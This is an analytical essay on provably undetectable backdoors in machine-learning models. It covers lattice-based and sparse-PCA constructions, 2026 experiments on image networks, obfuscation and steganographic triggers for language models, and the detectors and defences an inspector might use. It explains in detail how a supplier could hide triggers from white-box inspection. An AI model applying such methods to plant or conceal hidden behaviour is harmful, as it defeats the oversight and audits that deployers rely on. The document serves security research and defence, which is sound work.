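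Covariance tests belong to a broader family called statistical-query methods, which includes many other standard techniques. These methods use only averages of some function over all the directions, each accurate to within a set tolerance. Bruna and colleagues proved, without any hardness assumption, that the number of averages these methods need grows exponentially with n when γ is large enough, even if each average is extremely precise.

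An inspector who knew the key bk could detect the backdoor by computing the mean of cos(2π⟨g, bk⟩) over all the directions g. The mean is close to −1 in a backdoored network and close to 0 in a clean one. Without the key, the inspector would have to guess it. A slightly wrong guess gives a value near 0, which does not show how to adjust the guess, and the number of clearly different directions to try is exponential in n.

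An inspector with unlimited time could try every possible secret direction. The backdoor is therefore computationally undetectable but not statistically undetectable. The failure of averages also doesn't rule out every other approach. A lattice algorithm called LLL, which works with individual samples, would find the secret direction in feasible time if the pancakes had no thickness. It fails because the small random error e gives them thickness.

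### A second backdoor, in a sparse spike

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for other networks. It needs a source of random features that honest trainers already use, and a second source that contains a secret but that nobody can feasibly tell from the first. Their other example uses ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The classifier computes max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) for many random directions gᵢ, averages the results, and answers 1 if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only part that training sets.

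Here the secret is a direction v along which the random numbers vary more than they should. It has length 1 and is sparse, meaning that only k of its d entries differ from zero. Finding such a direction is the job of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. In the version that matters here, someone receives t samples and has to decide between two possible sources:

- plain noise, N(0, I), which has variance 1 in every direction
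- spiked noise, N(0, I + θvvᵀ), which has variance 1 + θ along the unknown direction v and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it

The trigger adds λv to the record, where λ is a chosen length. After a ReLU, a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. For a record of length 1, σ is 1, so the average feature is about 0.40. With θ at 1 and λ at 3, the trigger raises the variance for a typical record from 1 to about 19 and the average feature to about 1.74, which is above the threshold. The backdoor can turn a "stop" into a "let through" but not the reverse.

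Unlike the pancakes, the spike changes the variance, but sampling noise can hide it. If the network has as many features as there are numbers in the record, chance alone makes the largest measured variance in an honest network about 4. A spike that raises the true variance from 1 to at most 2 doesn't stand out.

A very sparse spike is easier to find, because the inspector can check the variance of each position separately. Suppose there are 10,000 positions and 10,000 features, and θ is 1. A normal position has a variance of 1, with a sampling error of about 0.014. If the spike is spread evenly over 100 positions, each has a variance of 1.01, which is too close to 1 to stand out. If it is spread over only 10, each has a variance of 1.1, which is above normal by seven times the sampling error, and the inspector will spot them.

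The proof sketch in the 2022 appendix requires only that θ stay below some constant, even for very sparse spikes, which is too loose. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives the stricter condition that θ must be well below k√(log d / t), which in the example is about 3.0 for 100 positions and 0.3 for 10. A supplier who wants to change very few numbers must therefore use a weaker spike, which requires a larger change to each number. The guarantee in that paper is also weaker than the pancake one, because the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as d grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

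### A working version in ordinary code

For four years the pancake backdoor had no published implementation that readers could check. In September 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* supplied one, using only two standard numerical libraries for the Python programming language. Its six authors wanted to know whether the attack needs specialised cryptographic tools, and found that it doesn't. One of them, Michael Collins, gives a US National Security Agency address, and the other five are at Old Dominion University in Virginia.

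The main test compared a backdoored network with a clean one trained on the same 6,000 examples. Each record had 64 numbers, the backdoored network had 1,200 features, and the key touched 10 positions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the clean model | 0.684 |
| Accuracy of the backdoored model | 0.688 |
| Answers flipped by the real key, first version | 0.869 |
| Answers flipped by a fake key, first version | 0.489 |
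| Answers flipped by the real key, thinner pancakes | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Answers flipped by a fake key, thinner pancakes | 0.488 to 0.500 |

The first version did not achieve the near-certain flip in the theorem because its pancakes were too thick. It allowed ⟨g, bk⟩ to differ from 1/2 by up to 0.1, and over 1,200 features the errors could add up to more than the classifier's margin. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 made the pancakes thin enough for the key to flip at least 99.9 per cent of answers at all ten combinations of record length, key size and network width that the researchers tried.

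Six statistical tests also failed to distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. Three examined the first-layer weights, two by comparing them with a bell curve and one by looking for outlying eigenvalues. The other three compared the models' answers and the strength of their scores.

These results confirm that the code behaves as the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. None of the six tests looks for a secret direction. The pancakes appear only in one particular combination of ten numbers, so a test that examines the weights one by one should miss them. To show that their tests were sensitive enough, the researchers ran them on pairs of clean models and again found no differences. That shows the tests seldom raise false alarms, but not that they can detect a backdoor, because a test that never flagged anything would also pass. Running the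 tests on a model with a crude backdoor that they ought to catch would have been more informative.

The researchers warn that nobody knows whether these sizes are cryptographically hard. The hardness proofs describe what happens as the sizes grow, so small cases may still be easy, just as factoring is hard in general but easy for small numbers. Their largest experiments used 128 inputs and a 40-position key, which they chose for convenience, while deployed lattice cryptography uses hundreds of dimensions. A specialist who attacked the ten-position version with lattice algorithms might well find the key.

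### What one seized trigger gives away

The pancake backdoor is easy to copy because, as with the doctored photograph at the border, subtracting the original record from the triggered one gives the key. The ministry may already have such a pair if it kept a traveller's earlier record. Even without one, it might be able to catch the supplier by examining its own logs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* notes that repeated use adds the same offset to many otherwise unrelated inputs, a pattern that the undetectability proof does not cover because it applies only to the model.

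A recovered key would also prove that the supplier had tampered with the model. The inspector could compute ⟨g, bk⟩ for each direction g and check whether the results fall near half-integers. In a clean network, each result has about a 2 per cent chance of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer, so the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁷. A supplier therefore risks exposure each time it sells a trigger for this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable with white-box access.

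The proofs are limited to networks with one hidden layer, and they require that layer's random weights to stay exactly as the supplier drew them. In most neural networks, training adjusts the initial random weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that their construction is a proof of concept in this respect, and they do not show that the backdoor would survive such adjustments.

### Doing better without the key

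The most serious objection is that the key gives its holder little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an outsider without the key can efficiently outperform the CLWE backdoor, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

The fake key in the 2026 experiment flipped 48.9 per cent of answers. It was a control, meant to show that the real key was special, but the result also means that a random shift reverses the model's answer about half the time. An outsider who can query the model therefore needs about two attempts to find a shift that works.

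The shift can also be much smaller than the key. By the classifier's formula, moving a record by a distance of 0.5 in any direction reduces the average correlation between its old and new feature values to about 0.7 per cent, so the new answer should be close to a coin toss. The key in the experiment had a length of about 6.3, more than twelve times that distance. The supplier can't shorten the key without spacing the pancakes more widely, which a spectral test can find.

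The ReLU backdoor seems to have a similar weakness. Without the key, anyone can triple every number in a record of length 1. This change has length 2 and raises the average feature from 0.40 to about 1.20, about as high as a trigger of the same length made with the key when θ is 1. The classifier in that example is crude, since every record of length 1 gives an average close to 0.40.

The outsider's method must work about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. If it succeeded noticeably more often on backdoored models, its success rate could be used to detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The fragility therefore comes from the type of classifier and also appears after honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random first layers resist adversarial examples, but this resistance cannot extend to input changes as large as the key.

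This greatly reduces the threat from this backdoor. The key's one remaining advantage is that it works almost every time, on any record, without a trial run. A traveller who gets a single attempt and has no access to the model might pay for that. But even without planting a backdoor, the supplier could use its own copy of the model to find a change that works for each customer's record, and sell that. The ministry should reject such a model because small random changes to a record reverse its answers, a flaw the ministry's inspector can find in an afternoon.

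The objection concerns how useful the key is, so it does not affect the proof of undetectability. If CLWE is hard, a supplier can plant a structure in the weights that no feasible inspection will find, even if the inspector also has the data and the training program. Full access to the weights is therefore not enough, in general, to establish that nobody tampered with them. To threaten a system like the ministry's face matcher, a supplier would need to achieve the same concealment in a network with many layers and have a key that lets them do something outsiders can't.

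## Do the proofs extend to modern deep networks?

The white-box proofs of 2022 need a known description of honest weights, which they get by using a random layer that training does not change. Nobody has such a description for the trained weights of a face matcher. Three papers from 2026 try to solve this problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds random noise to a trained network and hides the backdoor in the noise. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* offers a conjecture instead of a proof. Bogdanov and colleagues keep one random layer and train everything after it.

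### Hiding a signal in the last layers

An image classifier usually has two parts. The first, the encoder, contains most of the layers and turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The second part is one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. These layers turn the embedding into a score for each class, and the model outputs the class with the highest score.

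The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, changes only the fully connected layers of a finished model, not the encoder. The supplier picks a secret sparse direction in the embedding space and makes some units respond more strongly along it. The trigger is a faint pattern that moves any picture's embedding in that direction. The altered layers pass the signal forward, and the last one turns it into a high score for a class the supplier chose. An ordinary picture's embedding has almost no component along the secret direction, so its scores should barely change.

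To hide the alteration, the supplier also adds Gaussian noise to the same weights. If w is the list of weights that feed one unit, the proof compares two versions of it:

- noised: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is noise of equal strength in every direction, s is the secret direction, and ξ is a random number that differs from unit to unit. An inspector who knew w could subtract it, leaving plain noise in the first case and noise with a sparse spike in the second. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, which the 2022 ReLU backdoor also relies on.

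The proof works much like the one for the pancakes. Adding plain samples to an honest model's weights gives exactly a noised model, and adding spiked samples gives exactly a backdoored one, so a test that could tell the two models apart would also solve sparse PCA. For a network with several altered layers, the proof swaps in the backdoored layers one at a time. If no test can detect any single swap, no test can detect the combined change, as long as the number of layers stays fixed.

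### Attack success and lost accuracy

The researchers tried the attack on a small convolutional network, on ResNet-18 and on a Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and collections of house numbers and German traffic signs. The trigger could change each colour value by up to 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. The figures are averages over ten runs.

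| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
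| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Success on the traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. This is only a minor obstacle for a supplier, who can test the backdoor before delivery and start again if it is weak.

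The researchers then ran three published detectors, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger, on ten backdoored and ten noised models for each of the nine combinations. The mean advantage was 0.12. Chance alone would produce a figure of about that size, because the researchers averaged the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flagged the two kinds of model. With only ten models of each kind, a detector that flags 30 per cent of both will show a difference of about 0.16 on average.

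FeatureRE, one of the three, flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine combinations, so it would have had no advantage there against any backdoor. UNICORN, another of the three, flagged five of ten backdoored Vision Transformers trained on traffic signs and none of the noised ones, but ten models are too few to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for the attack. According to the theorem, no efficient test separates backdoored models from noised ones, yet measuring accuracy is an efficient test. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the backdoor lowered it by up to 9.1. A ministry that knew what accuracy to expect from ResNet-18 on house numbers could catch many of the backdoored models with an ordinary test set. It would struggle to catch the backdoored Vision Transformers, which lost at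 most 1.4 points.

The likely explanation is that the spikes in the experiments are far stronger than the theorem allows. The sparse PCA limit of k√(log d / t) again applies to the spike's strength θ, now measured relative to the noise. Here k is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction, d is the length of the embedding and t is the number of altered units. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, k = 22, d = 512 and t = 10, so the limit is about 17, ignoring constants. The settings in the paper's appendix put θ between 9,000 and 26,000.

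The researchers reply that θ does not grow faster than k as the layers widen, which is compatible with a condition about ever larger networks. But at the sizes they tested, an inspector with the original weights could subtract them and run a simple spectral test. The largest variance would be about 67 for plain noise but in the thousands with the spike. The theorem is supposed to cover this inspector, so its guarantee does not hold for the networks in the table. A real inspector would rarely have the original weights, and the backdoor may be much harder to find without them.

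A supplier could also remove most of the accuracy loss by fine-tuning the network before delivery, which means training it further on a few honest examples. The researchers tested fine-tuning as a defence. One pass over about 500 pictures raised the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1 to 79.1 per cent, but the trigger still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that a buyer who saw the accuracy recover might wrongly conclude that the backdoor had gone. The supplier would have to check that the trigger still worked, because on pictures of house numbers the same fine-tuning cut its success rate with ResNet-18 from 80.4 to 3.1 per cent.

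The trigger is the same for every picture, so one seized example reveals it, as with the pancake key. It is also unclear how much advantage the key gives its holder, because the paper measures how often the trigger works but not whether an outsider could compute an equally good pattern for the same model. Some of the triggers also worked on clean models, succeeding 28.6 per cent of the time on the small network trained on house numbers.

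### Strengthening directions the network already has

A network that has learned to tell deer from horses must have some internal direction that leads from one to the other. The attack in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by four researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also from May 2026, uses such a direction instead of a random one. The supplier estimates the direction from examples of the two classes, keeps only its largest entries and strengthens the network's response along it. A faint pattern added to a picture of a deer can then make the model classify it as a horse. Only the output layer differs from the clean model.

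The 2022 proof does not carry over to modern deep networks because trained weights are not independent Gaussian numbers and the secret direction is no longer random. An inspector can also estimate the key by looking for directions that separate classes. The researchers conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test would succeed even if the inspector knew both the key and the strength of the spike. They assume that the inspector cannot train clean models for comparison. Honest networks also respond strongly along directions that separate classes, so an unusually large variance could be a planted spike or something the network learned.

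The conjecture is hard to assess because it does not specify the settings, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no well-defined range for the spike's strength. Comparing the class pairs within the suspect model seems worth trying. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, so the inspector could check whether the response for one pair differs unusually from the other 44. The researchers did not try this defence, and honestly trained networks may vary too much between pairs for it to work.

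The experiments covered 16 combinations of network and class pair, using ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. The trigger succeeded 85 to 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 3 percentage points for the Vision Transformers and up to 9 for ResNet-18.

These success rates overstate what the backdoor contributes, because the same triggered pictures often fool the clean model. In 9 of the 16 combinations, they fooled it more than half the time. The researchers optimised the triggers for the backdoored models, so someone who attacked a clean model directly could probably fool it even more often.

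| Network and change of class | Trigger success, clean model | Trigger success, backdoored model | Backdoored model after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 92% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 92% |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 54% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 35% |
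| Vision Transformer, fat to background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row the backdoor does nearly all the work. In the last, the supplier gains almost nothing from it.

The last column shows one of five defences, which limits the size of the largest weights. Two others were adding random noise to the weights and fine-pruning, which removes weights the model hardly uses on ordinary pictures and then retrains it. The remaining two, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, are detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations. SmoothInv produced convincing triggers for other classes as well as the supplier's target, so it could not reliably identify the target.

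The paper's own figures suggest at least two exceptions to its conclusion that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. For the erythroblasts and the lymphocytes, clipping reduced the trigger's success to within 8 percentage points of its success on a clean model, while accuracy fell only from 97 to 96 per cent in one case and from 87 to 84 in the other. Clipping seems to have removed most of what the backdoor added in these two cases, but it did almost nothing in the other three rows, and an inspector would not know in advance whether it would work.

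Another experiment, on blood cells, varied the strength of the spike. The weakest spike succeeded 24 per cent of the time. A stronger one succeeded 97 per cent of the time with no measurable loss of accuracy, and the strongest always succeeded but cut accuracy from 98 to 81 per cent. For this class pair at least, a careful supplier could get nearly the full effect without measurably reducing the model's accuracy.

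### What should the inspector compare the model with?

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also criticises the proof behind the noise-based attack. That proof compares the backdoored model with the original weights plus noise, and the Norwegian researchers object that trained weights do not naturally follow this distribution. An honest supplier would normally deliver the original weights and has no obvious reason to add noise. Proving that backdoored models resemble noised ones might therefore do little to show that they resemble the models honest suppliers deliver.

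*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues that the clean reference distribution does not have to be typical, because one family of clean models that a detector cannot distinguish from backdoored ones is enough to defeat the detector. On this view, whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its answers, so noise too weak to change the answers cannot create one. A sound detector therefore has to pass the noised models, and it must pass the backdoored ones at nearly the same rate because it cannot tell the two apart.

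The premise holds fairly well in the experiments. The noised models gave the same answer as the originals on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of test pictures, and the triggers worked about equally often on both.

The argument rules out a detector that is right about every possible model, but the ministry needs only a test that passes the models honest suppliers actually deliver and refuses the backdoored ones. Wrongly refusing a noised model does no harm if no honest supplier delivers one.

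Suppose a test detects only added noise. It flags 2 of 100 ordinary models, 97 of 100 noised ones and 97 of 100 backdoored ones. Its advantage in the paper's game is zero because it flags noised and backdoored models equally often. The ministry needs to distinguish backdoored models from ordinary ones, and the test's advantage at that task is 0.95.

The theorem does not rule out such a test. The researchers say that a detector's advantage against noised models carries over to the originals, but this follows only if the detector judges models by their answers rather than by reading their weights. It is unclear whether anyone could build the noise test, because noise weak enough to leave the answers unchanged may also be hard to spot among irregular trained weights. If honest suppliers began to add noise for a good reason, such as protecting the people in the training data, the test would reject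 their models.

The dispute arises because an inspector cannot tell whether a trained network is unusual without knowing the range of models that honest training could have produced. For a random-feature network with 1,200 features, an inspector has 1,200 samples to check against a known bell curve. In a trained network, the weights depend on the training pictures, their order, the random starting values and many settings, and together they form a single sample from that range.

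Training more models in the same way would provide more samples, but the ministry cannot easily train one, and it would have to take the supplier's word for the data and the settings. Even 20 retrained copies would be a small sample, because the output layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 weights, which makes each copy a single point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The Norwegian researchers call the mathematical description of trained weights an open problem, and say that a proof for their own attack would probably need such a description.

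### A random first layer with training behind it

Bogdanov and colleagues (July 2026) avoid the problem by studying networks in which the honest procedure supplies the reference distribution. The first layer is a matrix A of Gaussian random numbers, which turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m of outputs and stays frozen during training. Random compression of this kind is a standard technique because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs.

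Training can change all the later layers, but there is a limit on how unevenly they may stretch and shrink distances. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

An honest trainer simply draws A at random. The dishonest supplier starts with the key:

1. It picks a key z, which is a random list of n signs, each +1 or −1.
2. It draws each row of A from the usual Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose product with z is almost zero.
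3. It trains the rest of the network honestly on top of A.

Since Az is almost zero, adding the key z to an input x hardly affects the first layer: A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. The later layers then receive nearly the same numbers and give nearly the same output. To find such a key, someone who has only A would need a whole-number combination of its columns that almost cancels out. The argument relies on earlier proofs that this is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard.

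A matrix drawn in this way may still look different from an honest one. A matrix may send many lists of signs close to zero, and the supplier could have started from any of them, so the procedure is more likely to produce matrices with more such solutions. The probability of each matrix is its honest probability multiplied by its number of solutions, N, and divided by the average of N. If N were the same for every matrix, backdoored and honest matrices would have exactly the same distribution.

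Suppose there were only two possible matrices, equally likely under honest training, and that one had 90 solutions and the other 110. The supplier would produce the first 45 per cent of the time and the second 55 per cent. The best possible test would answer "backdoored" whenever it saw the second matrix, and its advantage would be 0.05. For the general case, the proof bounds the total variation distance by how much N varies:

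distance ≤ √( ½ ln( E[N²] / E[N]² ) )

E stands for the average over honest matrices. In the small example, the ratio is 1.01 and the formula gives about 0.07, above the true value of 0.05.

Most of the proof shows that N varies very little for large Gaussian matrices. The ratio exceeds 1 by about m/n, apart from constants and a logarithm, so the distance is roughly √(m/n). With m = 100 outputs and n = 10,000 inputs, the distance is about 0.1. A certifier that passes 95 per cent of clean models would have to pass at least about 85 per cent of backdoored ones, however much computing power it had. With the same 100 outputs, the network would need a million inputs to reduce the distance to 0.01.

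An inspector can come close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the entries of A. In the example, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, because each row of the backdoored matrix cannot vary along the key. The total typically fluctuates by about 1,400, so this difference gives the inspector an advantage of only about 0.03.

The bound covers the whole network, not just its first layer, because honest and malicious suppliers use the same training procedure after that layer, and applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. The reference distribution is therefore what an honest supplier would deliver, provided honest suppliers build networks of this type.

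### How strong the key is

With the key, the supplier can make two different inputs produce almost identical outputs. The backdoor's strength is the smallest gap between outputs that the best outsider can achieve, divided by the gap achieved with the key. This ratio grows roughly as 2^(n/m)/√(nm), before the later layers reduce it. For n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs, it is about 10²⁷, again ignoring constants.

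The later layers weaken the guarantee because they may distort distances. The theorem assumes leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of turning them into 0. With the common factor of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength a hundredfold. Ten layers would leave a strength of about 10⁷, and 14 would leave no guarantee. A deeper network would need stronger compression in the first layer, or later units that shrink negative numbers less.

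### What the key could do to a face matcher

This backdoor makes the model give the same output for two distant inputs, whereas most backdoors make it give different outputs for nearly identical ones. The supplier can't freely choose the output, because it stays whatever it was for the original input. The second input is also restricted to the original plus the pattern of signs or a multiple of that pattern.

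A traveller on the ministry's watchlist would gain nothing by adding the key to an uploaded photograph, because the model would produce almost the same list of numbers and the alarm would still sound. The key also could not make one person's photograph match another's.

The supplier could add a large multiple of the key to a photograph of someone on the list. A human would see a picture obscured by noise, but the model would still report a match. The resulting alarm could be impossible for officials to confirm by eye, which is a nuisance but does not let anybody through. The danger is greater for software that uses embeddings to detect changes to a file, since the key would let someone alter the file without changing its embedding.

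Ordinary face matchers are outside the theorem because training normally changes their first layer. The limit on distortion also prevents later layers from reducing the number of values, which excludes most classifiers, since they end with one score per class. The face matcher of Zehavi and colleagues does have suitable dimensions, with 76,800 inputs and 512 outputs. If a supplier compressed the photograph to 512 numbers with a frozen random layer and never reduced the number again, √(m/n) would be about 0.08. The ministry could reasonably ask why the supplier had chosen such an unusual design. It could also offer to generate the random first layer itself, because the supplier cheats only at that step.

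Bogdanov and colleagues built a small version to show that such networks can learn. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each with 784 pixels, and a frozen first layer with 256 outputs. A simple classifier applied to the network's output was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent at best for linear models. In their illustration, the outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it were much closer than the outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the statistical guarantee means very little at this size. The researchers leave the exact distance to future work.

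They also measured the key's strength on single random matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The key reduced the gap to between 1.6 and 3.3 ten-billionths. The best of three algorithms without the key reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A fourth algorithm, the lattice algorithm LLL, finds the key if the supplier makes the gap too small, but in tests with up to 50 inputs it failed once the gap was large enough.

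These keys are much stronger than the theorem covers. A matrix of this size with no backdoor almost certainly maps no list of signs so close to zero, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could search for such a list and recognise the backdoor. The researchers accept this in their closing remarks and suggest, without proof, that the only tests able to detect the backdoor may be too slow to run. They also leave open whether a trainer could gain a stronger form of control than making inputs collide. A supplier would need that stronger control to get a listed traveller past the ministry's gate.

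## Do the proofs extend to language models?

The ministry would also like to use a language model to screen documents and help write its software. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. A backdoor in a language model can change everything the model writes, including commands that other software carries out, rather than a single answer as in a face matcher.

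One proof covers language models, even if the inspector holds all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to backdoor any trained network so that no feasible test can find the backdoor. But the theorem covers only comparisons with clean models that an honest supplier has deliberately scrambled before delivery, and nobody can yet scramble a language model in the way the theorem requires.

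### Scrambling a program

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. Cryptographers have a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no feasible test can reveal which one it was.

For example, one program might compute (a + b)² and another a² + 2ab + b². Their answers always agree, and after obfuscation nobody can tell which program is which by reading them, although anyone could before.

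The guarantee covers only programs that give the same output on every input, and a backdoored model's output differs from the clean one's on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues get round this by adding a check to the program and making it infeasible to tell whether any input can pass it.

### From network to circuit and back

The dishonest supplier follows five steps:

1. It trains a network in any way it likes.
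2. It converts the network into a Boolean circuit, which is a very large arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that work on bits.
3. It adds the backdoor to the circuit.
4. It obfuscates the circuit.
5. It converts the result back into a neural network.

An honest supplier does the same but leaves out step 3.

Converting an image network into a circuit introduces a small error, because the circuit rounds each input number to k bits. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, the error is at most L/2ᵏ. If L is 100 and k is 20, the error is at most about 0.0001. Language models don't need this rounding because their inputs are already discrete.

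The lock in step 3 uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that no feasible test can distinguish from random bits. The supplier picks a secret seed of, say, 128 bits and stores the generator's 256-bit output in the circuit as a target. The circuit reads a candidate seed from the lowest-order bits of each input, stretches it and compares the result with the target. It also checks a digital signature on the rest of the input. If both checks pass, the circuit gives the output the supplier chose. Otherwise it answers normally.

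In the ministry's photographs, the seed and a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest-order bits of 640 of the 76,800 numbers.

The proof gets from the clean circuit to the backdoored one in two changes, and no feasible test can notice either of them after obfuscation:

- **Add a lock with no key.** The target is 256 random bits. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed fits is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. A lock that never opens doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, so the obfuscation guarantee applies.
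- **Swap in a target that has a key.** The new target is the generator's output for the secret seed. Anyone who noticed the swap could tell that output from random bits, which the generator's security rules out.

The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 black-box construction. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the theorem therefore gives both white-box undetectability and non-replicability for any training method that ends with obfuscation. The pancake backdoor lacks non-replicability.

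### Would an obfuscated model look suspicious?

An obfuscated model would look suspicious today, because honest suppliers either hand over weights in a standard layout or keep them on their own servers. An inspector should easily be able to tell an obfuscated model from an ordinary one, and the theorem does not rule this out.

Even in a market full of obfuscated models, the inspector might recognise a backdoored model by its size. The guarantee covers only programs of the same size, and the backdoored language model contains a second, malicious language model that takes over when the lock opens. To hide the difference, honest suppliers would need a convention of padding their circuits with gates that do nothing. If the second model were as large as the first, they would have to pad their circuits to about twice the necessary size.

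A supplier could have an honest reason to obfuscate a model. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that obfuscation protects trade secrets and training data, and they compare it to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. But the purpose of obfuscation is to leave the recipient with little more than black-box access. Bogdanov and colleagues call it a "heavy cryptographic hammer" for turning black-box guarantees into white-box ones. A ministry that accepted an obfuscated model would hold all the weights but learn little more than it could by querying the model through an interface. It could instead insist on unobfuscated weights, to which the theorem would not apply.

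Such a model would currently take too long to run. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a more efficient scheme for indistinguishability obfuscation, but its abstract, revised in June 2026, still describes the technique as "far from practical". The paper estimates that its method speeds up one step by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, and that this step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time. If the step took only a billionth of a second, one run of the obfuscated program would take more than two million times the age of the universe.

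Suegami's team is part of PSE, a research group within the Ethereum Foundation. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more among its aims for 2026. By comparison, a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is about 17,000 bits.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough, and whether the informal obfuscation methods that software companies already use could produce a practical version. Such a version might take little compute to run, but the proof would not cover it.

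### Hiding a trigger in text

A photograph's low-order bits can carry a trigger without anyone noticing, but text has no such bits, since a reader can see every changed letter. Kalavasis and colleagues instead use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume there is one function that takes a prompt and a secret string of bits and returns an altered prompt, and another that recovers the bits from the altered prompt. The backdoored model applies the recovery function to every prompt, and if the result activates the backdoor, the malicious model writes the reply.

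In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0, and the same word with a common typo stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 such words, and about 64 of them would contain typos. That many typos would be conspicuous in a 1,000-word visa application, and a spelling corrector would erase the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues mention this defence and reply that modified attacks could get past it, but they don't build one. Encoding the bits as choices between synonyms would be less noticeable and would survive a spelling check.

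They also leave the construction of a good steganographic function to others. Their definition requires the recovery function to return the right bits, but it doesn't require the altered prompt to keep its meaning or look natural. A function that replaced the whole prompt with a row of digits could satisfy it. The theorem shows that the inspector can't find the backdoor in the model, but it doesn't cover whether an official would notice the trigger in a document.

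The text version also has no signature check, because a sentence doesn't divide neatly into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature. Someone who recovered the seed from a seized document could therefore hide the same seed in another document. Kalavasis and colleagues leave a non-replicable backdoor for language models to future work.

### A lock inside a transformer

A supplier could also build a cryptographic check into a language model without obfuscating the whole model. Andis Draguns and three co-authors took this approach in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), using the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They compile cryptographic operations directly into the transformer's weights, according to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). Compiling means working out which weights will perform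 a chosen calculation, instead of leaving training to find them.

The general principle resembles a password check. The weights store the output of a one-way function but not the input that produced it. The model applies the function to part of the prompt and compares the result with the stored value. An inspector can read the stored value and follow every step of the comparison, but can't recover the input that triggers the backdoor.

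A supplier might want any of three kinds of protection for a backdoor:

- An undetectable backdoor is one the inspector can't distinguish from its absence.
- An unelicitable backdoor is one the inspector can't activate, even after finding it.
- An unreadable payload means that the inspector can't learn what the backdoor would do. The payload is the hidden behaviour itself.

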